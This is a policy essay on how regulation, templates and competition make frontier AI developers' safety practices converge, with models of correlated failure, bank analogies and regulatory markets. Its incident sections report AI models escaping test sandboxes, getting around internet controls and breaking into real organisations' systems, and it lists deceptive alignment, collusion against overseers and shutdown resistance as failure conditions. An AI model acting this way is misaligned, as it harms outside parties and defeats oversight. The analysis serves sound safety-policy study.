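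All three mechanisms plausibly apply to frontier developers. They face political pressure even where no law binds them, and many signed the Seoul commitments before any legislature required a safety framework. They are very uncertain about how to measure catastrophic risk, and the practice of pairing thresholds with safeguards spread from one company to the next. They also hire from a small pool of researchers and use the same outside evaluators.

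Templates make copying easier. METR (2025) released an example framework, with sample language and blank sections, into the public domain, though it does not present the example as ideal. METR drew it mainly from the EU's Code of Practice and partly from its own list of elements common to developers' frameworks, so the framework of a company that adopts it will resemble both the Code and rivals' frameworks.

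Timing can help distinguish these mechanisms. If safety practices became more alike after an influential framework was published, regardless of what the law required, that would point to imitation rather than legal pressure. The timing of the common elements favours imitation and shared professional ideas, together with political pressure short of law. But the same people wrote company policies, advised governments and drafted templates during the same two or three years, so it is hard to say how much each mechanism contributed.

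Developers' safety practices may differ even when their formal policies are alike. The review *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* describes a related claim in this literature, that organisations often separate their formal structure from what they do. For example, two developers might set up similar risk committees to satisfy outsiders and still make release decisions quite differently.

### What the laws fix and what they leave open

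The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice details how companies can meet these duties. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter concerns only a small number of companies. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026.

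New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped the ban and follows California's SB 53 closely.

| Rule | Fixed for every covered developer | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety and security chapter | A framework and a report on each model for the EU's AI Office; assessment of risks from cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; outside evaluation, with exceptions | Risk levels, the amount of risk to accept, most choices of test and safeguard |
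| SB 53 | A published framework on ten topics, reviewed yearly; a public report with each new model; reports of critical incidents, usually within 15 days | Thresholds, tests, safeguards, how far to use outside assessors |
| RAISE Act | A published framework much like California's; incident reports within 72 hours | Much the same as in California |

SB 53 is much more specific about which topics a developer's safety framework must cover than about what the framework must contain on each. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds, applies safeguards, uses third parties, secures its models and handles risks from its own internal use of them, among other things. The law doesn't set those thresholds or name any tests.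 The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. This requirement seems the most likely to make practices alike, because every developer will consult the same standards, but a developer may still explain that it follows them only in part.

The EU Code is more detailed, and its effect on variety depends on how it treats unusual methods. The chapter's lead drafters call it a voluntary tool and "a way of complying" in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's duties, and it must persuade the regulator that its own approach is adequate. That takes time and leaves the company less certain of its legal position, so a voluntary code can make practices more alike without forbidding other approaches.

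For companies that do sign, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models: Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard that rises as the field advances. Appropriate measures will often have to be at least "the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. If one developer invents a much better test for hacking ability and the field accepts it, its rivals can no longer safely rely on the old test, so they adopt the new one or something as good. The standard improves practice by spreading better methods, which makes developers' practices more alike almost by design.

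Samwald and colleagues also left room for developers to depart from common practice. If a company can show that a different, more efficient method is at least as safe, the Code treats it as an advance in the state of the art. This is difficult to show when nobody has a reliable measure of catastrophic risk, so an untested method could be better than the usual one and still be harder to defend to a regulator. If the developer succeeds, the Code encourages its rivals to consider adopting the method.

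The Code also reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the company may then not have to publish summaries of its framework and model report. It may also skip the independent outside evaluation. The comparison rests on benchmark scores and on characteristics such as the model's architecture, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company usually has that information only about its own models, so the exemption mostly gives each company a reason to keep its next model close to its last one. It has little effect on how similar companies are to each other.

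Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the full Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer had signed as of August 2025. Although Mistral signed, Future of Life Institute reviewers found no published framework from the company in 2026. The Code requires signatories with sufficiently advanced models to have a framework and give it to the AI Office. They have to publish only a summary, and only where that is needed to reduce risk. Outsiders who compare public documents could therefore miss some of the similarity that the Code produces.

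### Commitments that depend on rivals

Developers' own frameworks create some of the strongest pressure to make safety practices more alike. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. The provision requires OpenAI to first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

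Anthropic's change went further. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

There is a reasonable argument for both changes. If a careless company already offers a dangerous capability, a careful company's safeguards prevent less harm but are just as much of a burden. A careful company that pauses alone may also let a less careful one take the lead. An unconditional promise that the company would break under pressure isn't worth much, and by making a conditional promise the company is at least more honest about what it will do.

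When several companies have such clauses, one lax developer can lead the others to weaken their safeguards. Suppose that three developers have safeguards of strength 9, 7 and 3 on an invented scale, and the third releases a dangerous model. The other two have clauses that let them come down to just above the least strict rival. If both use them fully, they drop to 4. The three developers' practices are then much more alike, but their average strength has fallen from 6.3 to 3.7. The clauses don't require the third developer to improve when its rivals are stricter.

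OpenAI's conditions should make a fall of this size unlikely, because cutting strong safeguards by more than half would probably increase the risk. But OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met. Anthropic's clause has a different weakness. Nobody has a significant lead in a close race, so if every developer adopted the clause, none would have to pause, even if they would all have preferred a general pause. The clause matters most when the race is close, which is also when competitive pressure is greatest.

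A common legal minimum can limit this kind of levelling down. If the law in the example required a strength of at least 6, the third developer would have to strengthen its safeguards to 6, and the others would have little reason to use their clauses. SB 53 sets no minimum strength for safeguards. It requires a developer to follow its published framework, but a developer whose framework contains a clause about rivals can use that clause and still be following the framework. The developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

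### A higher floor or less variety

Regulation can make practices more alike by strengthening the weakest safeguards or by changing those that already exceed the minimum. Suppose five developers' safeguards have strengths of 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9, and a new law requires at least 5. If the two weakest rise to 5 and nobody else changes, the range shrinks from 7 points to 4 only because the weakest safeguards improved. If instead the developer at 9 cuts back to 6 because the law doesn't reward the extra effort, the industry loses some protection. It may also lose protection if the three strictest developers keep their strengths but all switch to the same test, since their different tests might have caught different problems. A single measure of likeness would rise in all three cases, so it is more useful to compare only the developers that were already above the minimum.

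Anthropic offers the clearest comparison of frameworks before and after SB 53 took effect. In December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, which covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two months later, version 3.0 of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the pause pledge and the hacking category.

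Anthropic's legal document expanded to match the list of dangers in SB 53, while its voluntary policy became less like OpenAI's on hacking and weaker on pausing. This slightly resembles the separation between formal structure and practice that sociologists describe, although the fines under SB 53 limit that separation. The pattern is weak evidence that the law caused either change to the voluntary policy, because Anthropic tied the new pause rule to competitors, and OpenAI had adopted its own clause about rivals five months before California's governor signed the law.

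The evidence is even thinner for the other leading developers. Their weakened pledges to pause suggest that some commitments well above the legal minimum were getting weaker. But the laws don't require such pledges, and competition is a simpler explanation than regulation. The Future of Life Institute's data also show that the American developers still had different thresholds and ways of making decisions after five months under SB 53.

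Supporters of rules like SB 53 can point to that result. A law that requires each developer to write and publish its own plan, without specifying what the plan must say, should preserve the variety that a list of required tests would destroy. Publication may even make variety more useful, because outsiders can compare the plans and notice when one company tests for a danger that the others have missed.

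This reply is convincing about what the law requires but less convincing about what companies will do. A company that borrows accepted wording from a rival's plan has less to explain if something goes wrong. SB 53 also gives lawyers a reason to remove unusual commitments, since a developer can be fined for breaking a specific promise it never had to make. "We will test every model for X each month" is riskier to publish than "we will test as appropriate". If most companies respond this way, their plans will become vaguer and therefore more alike, while their actual tests may stay as varied as before. Later versions of the plans should show whether this is happening.

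## When do shared safety practices make failures worse?

Similar practices increase the risk of correlated failure, in which several safeguards or developers fail together because they share a flaw. But similar practices can also make it less likely that even one developer fails. Which effect matters more depends on how many developers have to fail before serious harm follows.

### Five developers and a hidden flaw

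Suppose five developers each rely on a safeguard that has a 10% chance of failing because of a hidden flaw. If they use different safeguards and the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and the chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. If they all use the same safeguard, a flaw in it affects all five, so the chance that at least one fails and the chance that all five fail are both 10%.

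The average number of failures is 0.5 in both cases. Sharing a safeguard only changes how the failures are spread.

| Failures needed for serious harm | Chance with five separate safeguards | Chance with one shared safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 41% | 10% |
| At least 2 | 8.1% | 10% |
| At least 3 | 0.86% | 10% |
| At least 4 | 0.046% | 10% |
| All 5 | 0.001% | 10% |

The shared safeguard is much safer if one failure is enough to cause serious harm, slightly worse if harm takes two failures, and more than eleven times worse if it takes three.

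Help with making a biological weapon probably belongs in the top row, because someone seeking it can try one company's model after another and needs only one to answer. The lower rows matter where developers' systems back each other up. For example, a business that notices its AI supplier's model misbehaving can switch to a rival's, but switching doesn't help much if the rival's model has the same flaw.

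The table assumes that the shared safeguard is as good as the separate ones. If a regulator chose the best one available, its chance of a flaw might be only 5%. Sharing it would then be safer where harm takes two failures, since 5% is less than 8.1%, but where harm takes three, harm would still be almost six times as likely as with separate safeguards. If the regulator chose badly and the chance of a flaw was 30%, the shared safeguard would still be better where one failure is enough, but the average number of failures would triple to 1.5. Where harm takes all five failures, the shared safeguard is better only if its chance of a flaw is below 0.001%, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that by testing.

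Real developers share some things and not others. Suppose each developer still has a 10% chance of failing, but this now includes a 1% chance that all five fail together because of a flaw in something they all use, such as a supplier's software. The chance that at least one fails falls slightly, from 41% to 39%, but the chance that all five fail rises about a thousandfold, from 0.001% to 1%. One shared component can account for nearly all the risk of joint failure, so counting the practices that developers have in common is a poor way to estimate that risk.

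These figures also leave out what happens once someone discovers a flaw. When developers share a safeguard, one discovery lets all of them repair it at the same time, while five separate flaws must each be discovered. But separate flaws will usually be discovered at different times, so one developer's accident can warn the others before they have their own.

### Banks that diversify in the same way

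Bank regulators face a similar trade-off. A bank diversifies by spreading its money over several assets, so that a loss on one is less likely to ruin it. But if every bank spreads its money over the same assets, the same losses can ruin all the banks.

Imagine two banks and two assets. Each asset independently has a 10% chance of losing 30% of its value, a 20% chance of losing 12%, and a 70% chance of losing nothing. A bank fails if it loses 20% or more. If the banks hold different assets, each has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1%.

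Now suppose each bank puts half its money in each asset. A 30% loss on one asset alone costs a bank 15% of its money, which it survives. It fails only if one asset loses 30% and the other loses at least 12%, which has a 5% chance of happening. But the banks now have identical holdings, so they always fail together. Diversification has halved each bank's risk of failure but made it five times as likely that both fail.

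Whether that is a good trade depends on the cost of a double failure. If a single failure costs 1 and a double failure costs *c*, the expected cost is 0.18 + 0.01*c* when the banks hold different assets and 0.05*c* when they hold the same ones. Diversifying is better when *c* is above 4.5.

Wagner argues in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (2010) that diversification lowers each institution's chance of failure but makes a crisis of the whole system more likely. If such a crisis has extra costs beyond those of the individual failures, the best amount of diversification is less than full and may be very low.

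Beale and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, study the choice this creates for a regulator, who can let each bank make itself as safe as possible or require banks to differ to some degree. They think the total cost of bank failures tends to grow faster than the number of failures, because an economy can tolerate an isolated failure but struggles to absorb many at once.

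A regulator can require banks to hold different assets and still let each one diversify. With four assets like those in the example, one bank could hold two and the other bank the remaining two. Each bank would still have only a 5% chance of failing, and the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. This only works if there are enough different assets for both banks to diversify without overlapping. In AI, the equivalent is having enough different safety methods that work.

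The rules of the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, may have made banks alike in this way. In 1996 the committee decided to let large banks use their own statistical models to work out how much capital to hold against trading losses. But every model had to estimate the loss that the bank's positions would exceed in only one ten-day period in a hundred. Banks had to estimate this loss from past prices, and a year of data was enough.

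Banks could therefore use different models and still react to the same events in the same way. A long calm period made trading look safe to all of them. When prices began to fall and swing more widely, risk estimates rose at many banks at once, which gave each bank a reason to sell. The sales pushed prices down further and raised the estimates again.

It is hard to say how much this contributed to the 2008 crisis, even leaving aside how leniently supervisors applied the rules, because many banks had also made similar bets on American housing and relied on short-term borrowing. The later Basel II rules, which let banks use their own models for ordinary loans too, explain little of the crisis because large American banks had not yet switched to them when it began. Haldane and May, in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), describe a broader problem. New financial instruments offered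 individual institutions the prospect of high returns at seemingly little risk, and hardly anyone considered how these instruments affected the stability of the whole system.

One bank's failure can cause another's. When a bank fails, its lenders lose money, and when it sells assets in a hurry, it lowers the value of the same assets at other banks. Even a well-run bank can fail this way, which is why Haldane and May compare financial networks with food webs and the spread of disease. An AI developer's safeguard doesn't normally get weaker because a rival's has failed, so the 2008 crisis is a poor guide to how bad a shared flaw in AI would be. The two-bank example applies better to AI, because its banks fail together only through what they have in common.

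Some failures can spread from one developer to another, though. In a July 2026 hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an OpenAI model used an access token that another developer's AI agent had left exposed online, according to OpenAI (2026).

Shared practices are also more dangerous in AI than in banking because attackers deliberately search for weak safeguards, while falling prices can hurt banks without anyone targeting them. A trick that defeats a safeguard used by five developers gives access to five models, so attackers have more reason to search for it.

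### Do alignment methods fail under the same conditions?

A single developer usually combines several safety methods, hoping that one will work where another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten methods that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent and harm occurs only if all ten fail, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. If the methods always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with one method.

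They examine seven methods of alignment, which means making an AI system behave as intended, and ask which would be vulnerable under each of seven conditions:

- Developers can't or won't bear the method's cost, which is often a loss of performance.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in their development to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude against the people overseeing them.
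- Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

Three of the cheapest methods have nearly the same weaknesses. They are reinforcement learning from human feedback, a version that replaces the human raters with an AI following written principles, and weak-to-strong training, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai judge that the last two are vulnerable under all the conditions they consider except cost, six in total. Human feedback is vulnerable under five of those six, because it involves no second AI that could collude. All three fit easily into the usual way of building a language model, which makes them cheap but also exposes them to the same problems.

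The safety methods with the fewest weaknesses have bigger drawbacks for developers. One is "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so a company that adopted it would risk falling behind. If they are right, competition could make safety methods alike even without regulation, because every developer would choose from the same few methods that let it keep up with competitors.

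Dung and Mai also argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method if it fails under different conditions. Suppose a developer's existing method has a 10% chance of failing. If the developer adds a method that has a 5% chance of failing, but fails only when the first does, the chance that both fail is 5%. If it instead adds a method that has a 30% chance of failing, independently of the first, the chance that both fail is only 3%. One promising pair is debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. According to Dung and Mai's table, the only condition that clearly makes both fail is that good behaviour does not carry over to new situations.

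Developers can also benefit from keeping a method in reserve, such as another way to train their models in case they begin to resist being shut down.

This analysis is a reasonable start but weak evidence about how correlated failures would be. Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory, and they reasoned about each method without testing any. Some of their judgements are also inconsistent. In their table, they mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both.

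Safety techniques that share a weakness on the list can still fail at different times. Human feedback and AI feedback are both listed as vulnerable to capability advances, but human feedback fails when models become too advanced for people to judge, even if that happens gradually. AI feedback fails when one generation is so far ahead of the last that the older model can't judge the newer one. Steady progress could therefore defeat human feedback but not AI feedback. The analysis also leaves out monitoring and safety testing, which may well fail under different conditions from training techniques.

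Even so, it suggests a problem with using developers' published frameworks to judge how much their safety practices differ. Two developers could have different thresholds, committees and tests but still train their models with methods that fail under the same conditions.

### One contractor and four developers

A clear case of correlated failure came to light in 2026. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests that were meant to stay inside a simulation. The security company Irregular ran tests for all four developers, and an error in its test environment left the models connected to the internet.

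The developers' statements support the connection to different degrees. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names Irregular in connection with all three incidents. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a test built by the same partner. OpenAI names Irregular for one incident. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Pardesi and Dey's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

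The evidence from Google's own statements is a little weaker. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed Irregular's involvement. But Google security executive Heather Adkins refers only to "our training partner" in her statement in Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the breaches at all four companies were part of the same issue, which removes most of the doubt.

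Two other incidents that summer did not involve Irregular. In one, OpenAI's models reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. In the other, the AI Security Institute deliberately gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic internet access during a test but did not tell them clearly how they could use it, and the models went beyond the exercise.

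Irregular and Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, disagree about whether the Irregular cases count as one failure or several. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular traces them to "a single evaluation scenario" and says they are not materially separate. Woodward told The Record that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident. He seems to be right, since different models broke into different organisations. Anthropic also says its first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Irregular's description unless Irregular means the environment the scenarios ran in.

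The discovery of the flaw shows both a benefit and a drawback of sharing a supplier. Cases went back to January, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection until late July, when the Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. One developer's search helped uncover a problem that affected at least three others. The public found out more slowly. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined in early August to say whether it had other affected clients. Google confirmed its incidents six weeks later.

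These incidents are not good evidence that sharing a contractor increased the total harm. Each break-in harmed an outsider whether or not any other developer failed, so it belongs in the top row of the five-developer table. If the four developers had used four contractors equally prone to error, the average number of affected developers would have been the same, and the chance that at least one was affected would have been higher. The failures in OpenAI's and the AI Security Institute's tests are also a reason to doubt that separate testers would have avoided trouble.

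A shared error in measurement would be more worrying. If a contractor's tests understated every model's hacking ability, several developers might release dangerous models with weak safeguards, and no break-in during testing would alert them. There is no evidence that Irregular's tests did this.

There is also no sign that regulation led the four developers to the same contractor. Anthropic uses outside partners because they offer more diverse tests than it could build alone. As with the bank regulator's problem, a developer that adds a popular contractor's tests makes its own testing more varied but the industry's testing more alike. A law requiring outside testing could strengthen this effect if only a few contractors could do the work.

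### Varied methods and common tests

Variety also helps developers find out which methods work. Suppose each new safety method has a 20% chance of being much better than the current ones. If five developers try five different methods, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. If they all try the same method, the chance is 20%. Separate safeguards are more likely to produce at least one failure for the same reason, but a success has an extra benefit because the other developers can copy it.

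Developers can copy a successful safety method only if they know that it worked, which is hard to find out. Developers differ in many ways at once, so a good safety record might be due to the method, the model or luck. With no record of catastrophes to go by, they have to compare methods mainly through tests and near misses.

The best argument for common tests is that they let people compare safeguards. If one developer's safeguard blocks 99% of easy attacks and another's blocks 90% of hard ones, nobody can tell which is better. Running both against the same attacks would show which one works better.

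Anthropic's models, for example, behaved differently in the real break-ins, and one of them stopped after concluding that its target was real. But Anthropic warned against reading much into these differences, because the incidents were not a controlled comparison. It later recreated one of the scenarios as a simulation and tested several models in it. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, the model from the original incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Those figures are much easier to compare, though Anthropic was cautious about how well simulated behaviour predicts real-world behaviour.

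Results from a common test also need to be reported in full. The AI Security Institute's test recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lupa.cz's *OpenAI přiznala další úniky AI agentů z testovacího prostředí na internet*. The large difference between these counts could be misleading without the number of runs for each model.

The main danger of shared tests is that every developer can miss the same problem. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of such serious misbehaviour. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted area. If every developer had relied on the same tests, they would all have had this gap.

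A regulator could reduce this danger by requiring every developer to run a few common tests and publish the results, while letting each choose its own safeguards and add its own tests. The regulator would need to replace the common tests regularly, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them.

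## How would competing private verifiers oversee AI developers?

Developers can learn to pass any fixed set of tests, so someone has to keep designing new ones. In a regulatory market, private regulators licensed by the government would do this and compete for developers' business. Supporters expect the competition to produce better and more varied methods of oversight, while critics expect it to make the regulators lenient. The full scheme is still a proposal, but some American states have passed laws that borrow parts of it.

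### How a regulatory market works

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, first released the proposal as a preprint in December 2019, when Clark worked at OpenAI. They argued that governments write rules too slowly for AI and have too little money to invent better methods of regulation. But an industry that regulates itself doesn't answer to the public. They proposed the regulatory market as an answer to both problems. The 2026 article keeps the same structure and applies it to frontier models. The market works as follows:

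1. The government sets outcomes. These can be numbers, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or principles, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety.
2. Private regulators, which can be companies or non-profits, apply for licences. Each has to show that its approach achieves the outcomes.
3. Every AI company that the scheme covers must sign a contract with a licensed regulator. It can choose which one, and it can switch later.
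4. The regulator oversees the company. It can write rules, demand data, run tests and, if the government allows it, collect fines. A regulator of self-driving cars might use machine learning to find risky behaviour in the cars' data.
5. The government checks the results. In banking, for example, it could look for money laundering in a random sample of transactions from one regulator's clients. It can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator that does badly.

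In Hadfield and Clark's proposal, private regulators compete on cost, and the threat of losing their licence is meant to keep up the quality of their oversight. The threat works only if the government can tell when quality has fallen, which is fairly easy for self-driving cars because crashes are common enough to count.

Outcomes are much harder to measure for Hadfield and Clark's frontier example, the danger that someone might use a model to make a biological weapon. Developers would have to hire a licensed company to "red-team" their models, or attack them to find flaws. To get a licence, the company would have to show that its testing justifies "high confidence" that a model can withstand the best known attacks. A government group of experts would decide what counts as high confidence and could make the standard more specific over time. The group would be judging the quality of the testing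 rather than measuring an outcome, so a company could skimp on testing for years before anyone noticed.

### Seven regulators and three techniques

Hadfield and Clark expect regulators to develop different methods, because investors could back several technologies at once and engineers could leave AI companies to start regulators. They illustrate this with an imaginary global market for regulating facial recognition, where the aim is for the technology to work equally well for different demographic groups. Three of the seven regulators in this market check that the training data represents the population, three run statistical tests on samples of the system's results, and one uses panels of people, rather like juries, to judge whether individual cases were fair.

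| Country | Regulators it licenses | Reason for leaving some out |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 7 | None left out |
| B | 1 to 6 | Doubts about human panels |
| C | 4 to 7 | Doubts about checking only the training data |

A company that hires Regulator 1 can sell in countries A and B, while one that hires Regulator 4 can sell in A, B and C. A company that hires Regulator 7 can sell in A and C, and could also hire Regulator 6 to enter B if that market is worth the cost. Companies don't have to satisfy a different regulator in every country, and each country still decides which methods it trusts.

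The example is mainly meant to show how licensing could work across borders, and it assumes that regulators use a variety of methods. That variety might not last, because only Regulators 4, 5 and 6 have licences in all three countries, and all of them use statistical tests. A company that wants to sell in all three countries and pay for only one regulator has to choose one of these. Frontier developers want to sell almost everywhere, so they would have a strong reason to choose the technique that the most countries accept. Regulators with other techniques could lose their clients even if their techniques were just as good.

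Two things could work against this. A company could get access to all three countries by hiring both Regulators 1 and 7, though it would have to pay both. Companies might also lobby Country B to accept human panels, as Hadfield and Clark expect. But Hadfield and Clark also suggest that a poorer country could rely on oversight that richer countries have already arranged, which would further expand the market for the richer countries' preferred methods.

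### The limits that Hadfield and Clark concede

Frontier AI may have too few developers to support a competitive market of regulators. Hadfield and Clark write that such a market would be hard to sustain with only two or three AI companies, because each regulator needs several clients and has to be at risk of losing them. Even with five developers, there would be room for only two regulators if each developer hired one regulator and each regulator needed at least two clients. Regulators could also serve smaller AI companies, but few of those would need tests for the most dangerous abilities.

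Competition could also fail if one regulator grows too large, if switching is difficult, or if regulators collude. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments could limit each regulator's market share and make switching easier. With two regulators and five clients, though, a limit on market share wouldn't leave the clients much choice.

Hadfield and Clark also accept that private regulators might try to win business by helping their clients cheat. They hope rival regulators would expose the cheating and government would punish it. That requires a government with enough money, technical staff and political will, and they admit their scheme can't supply the political will. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as examples of what happens when government oversight of such arrangements is weak.

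One claimed advantage is that government might have to supervise only five or ten private verifiers instead of, say, 1,000 AI companies. This doesn't help much at the frontier, where there are perhaps a dozen developers. An accident could also lead legislators to dictate the details of regulation themselves. That would remove the verifiers' freedom, which is supposed to produce different methods.

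### A model of how to pay regulators

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) use a model from evolutionary game theory to ask how a government should pay private regulators so that they do good work. This theory assumes that people mostly copy whoever is doing better than they are.

The model has 50 regulators, 50 AI companies and a government that sets the regulators' incentives. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good tools, which costs it 1 unit. In the main example, a regulator with good tools catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a regulator without them never does. Each company sees what its regulator has chosen, then follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or safe only if its regulator has good tools.

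The companies race in pairs to develop a new AI capability. The winner's prize is worth 100 units, and being safe costs 1. An unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast, and getting the money sooner raises the value of its prize to 150, but it has a 60% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize. An unsafe company beats a safe one, so its expected gain is 150 × 0.4 = 60. Two safe companies each have an even chance of winning, so each has an expected gain of 50 − 1 = 49. Each company is therefore tempted to skip safety, even though both would be better off if both were safe.

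A good regulator removes the incentive to be unsafe by slowing any unsafe company it catches to half the speed of a safe one. A company slowed this way has a one-in-three chance of winning, so the expected payoff from being unsafe is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 44, which is less than the 49 from being safe.

| A company's expected payoff | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, with a poor regulator | 49 | −1 |
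| Unsafe, with a poor regulator | 60 | 30 |
| Safe, with a good regulator | 49 | 39 |
| Unsafe, with a good regulator | 44 | 25 or less |

Regulation is useful in the model only when the risk of disaster is in a certain range. If r is the risk and s is the speed advantage of being unsafe, and the small cost of safety is ignored, society is better off with safe companies when

r > 1 − 1/s

but companies learn to be safe without a regulator only when

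r > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s at 1.5, these limits are 33% and 78%. Bova and colleagues call the range between them the "dilemma zone".

They compare two ways of paying regulators. A "bounty incentive" pays a regulator only for catching unsafe companies. It fails because companies behave safely when they see that their regulator is good. A good regulator then catches nobody and loses the 1 unit it invested, while a poor regulator also catches nobody but has spent nothing. Regulators therefore learn not to invest, and companies go back to being unsafe.

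A "vigilant incentive" pays every regulator, and the government takes the money back if it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour. Suppose the payment is 1.2 units and being a good regulator costs an extra 1 unit. A good regulator whose clients are safe keeps 0.2 units, while a poor regulator whose clients are unsafe loses the payment and ends up with nothing. Regulators therefore have a reason to invest in being good, as long as the payment is larger than the extra cost.

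Unsafe behaviour can still return after some companies come to act safely whatever their regulator does, because regulators then stop investing. Very large payments or very high detection rates lead regulators to slow companies down even where the risk is low and society would gain more from speed.

The argument against bounties is convincing, because it would apply to almost any regulator that deters the behaviour it earns money for catching. The case for vigilant incentives depends more on the model's assumptions. The government has to discover what a poor regulator missed. If it discovers only a share q of these cases, a poor regulator keeps its payment the rest of the time, and investing is worthwhile only if

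payment × q > 1

With a payment of 1.2, the government would have to discover more than 83% of the missed cases. If it could discover only half, the payment would have to exceed 2. A government that could find most unsafe behaviour by itself would need private regulators less.

The model also assigns each company a regulator, so it can't test whether companies would choose lenient ones. Bova and colleagues expect companies would pay more to regulators they think will judge them favourably, but leave collusion and capture to future work.

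Bova and colleagues also find that a regulatory market does better than direct government regulation. With the same 60% detection rate, the government deters all unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, but it also slows companies down where society would prefer them to take risks. In those cases, private regulators mostly stop investing because the incentives no longer reward it. The comparison is a little unfair to governments, since it assumes that they never relax their oversight. It also assumes that a disaster harms only the company that caused it, which Bova and colleagues admit is inaccurate. They find that once disasters do enough harm to outsiders, excessive regulation is no longer a major concern, and avoiding it was the regulatory market's main advantage over government.

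### What the new laws require

The American laws and bills use private verifiers in quite different ways.

| Law or bill | Status | Must developers have an audit? | Role of the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 9, 2026 | No | The state can approve expert auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs) |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 9, 2026 | No | Auditors who check compliance with state law must register from 2029 |
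| Connecticut pilot | Enacted in spring 2026 | Companies appear free to opt in | The state can approve up to five IVOs |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028 | An auditor checks whether the developer followed its own plan |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Yes, for the largest developers | Licensed IVOs audit risk management and report to federal overseers |

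SB 813 differs greatly from Hadfield and Clark's proposal. Its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't set a safety outcome that developers must reach. The state approves IVOs based on their expertise, independence and proposed methods, and developers don't have to hire one.

A developer that wants an audit chooses and pays the verifier. SB 813 lets IVOs charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates" but bans any payment that depends on the result. According to LawAI, developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers in Connecticut and under the FRONTIER Act too.

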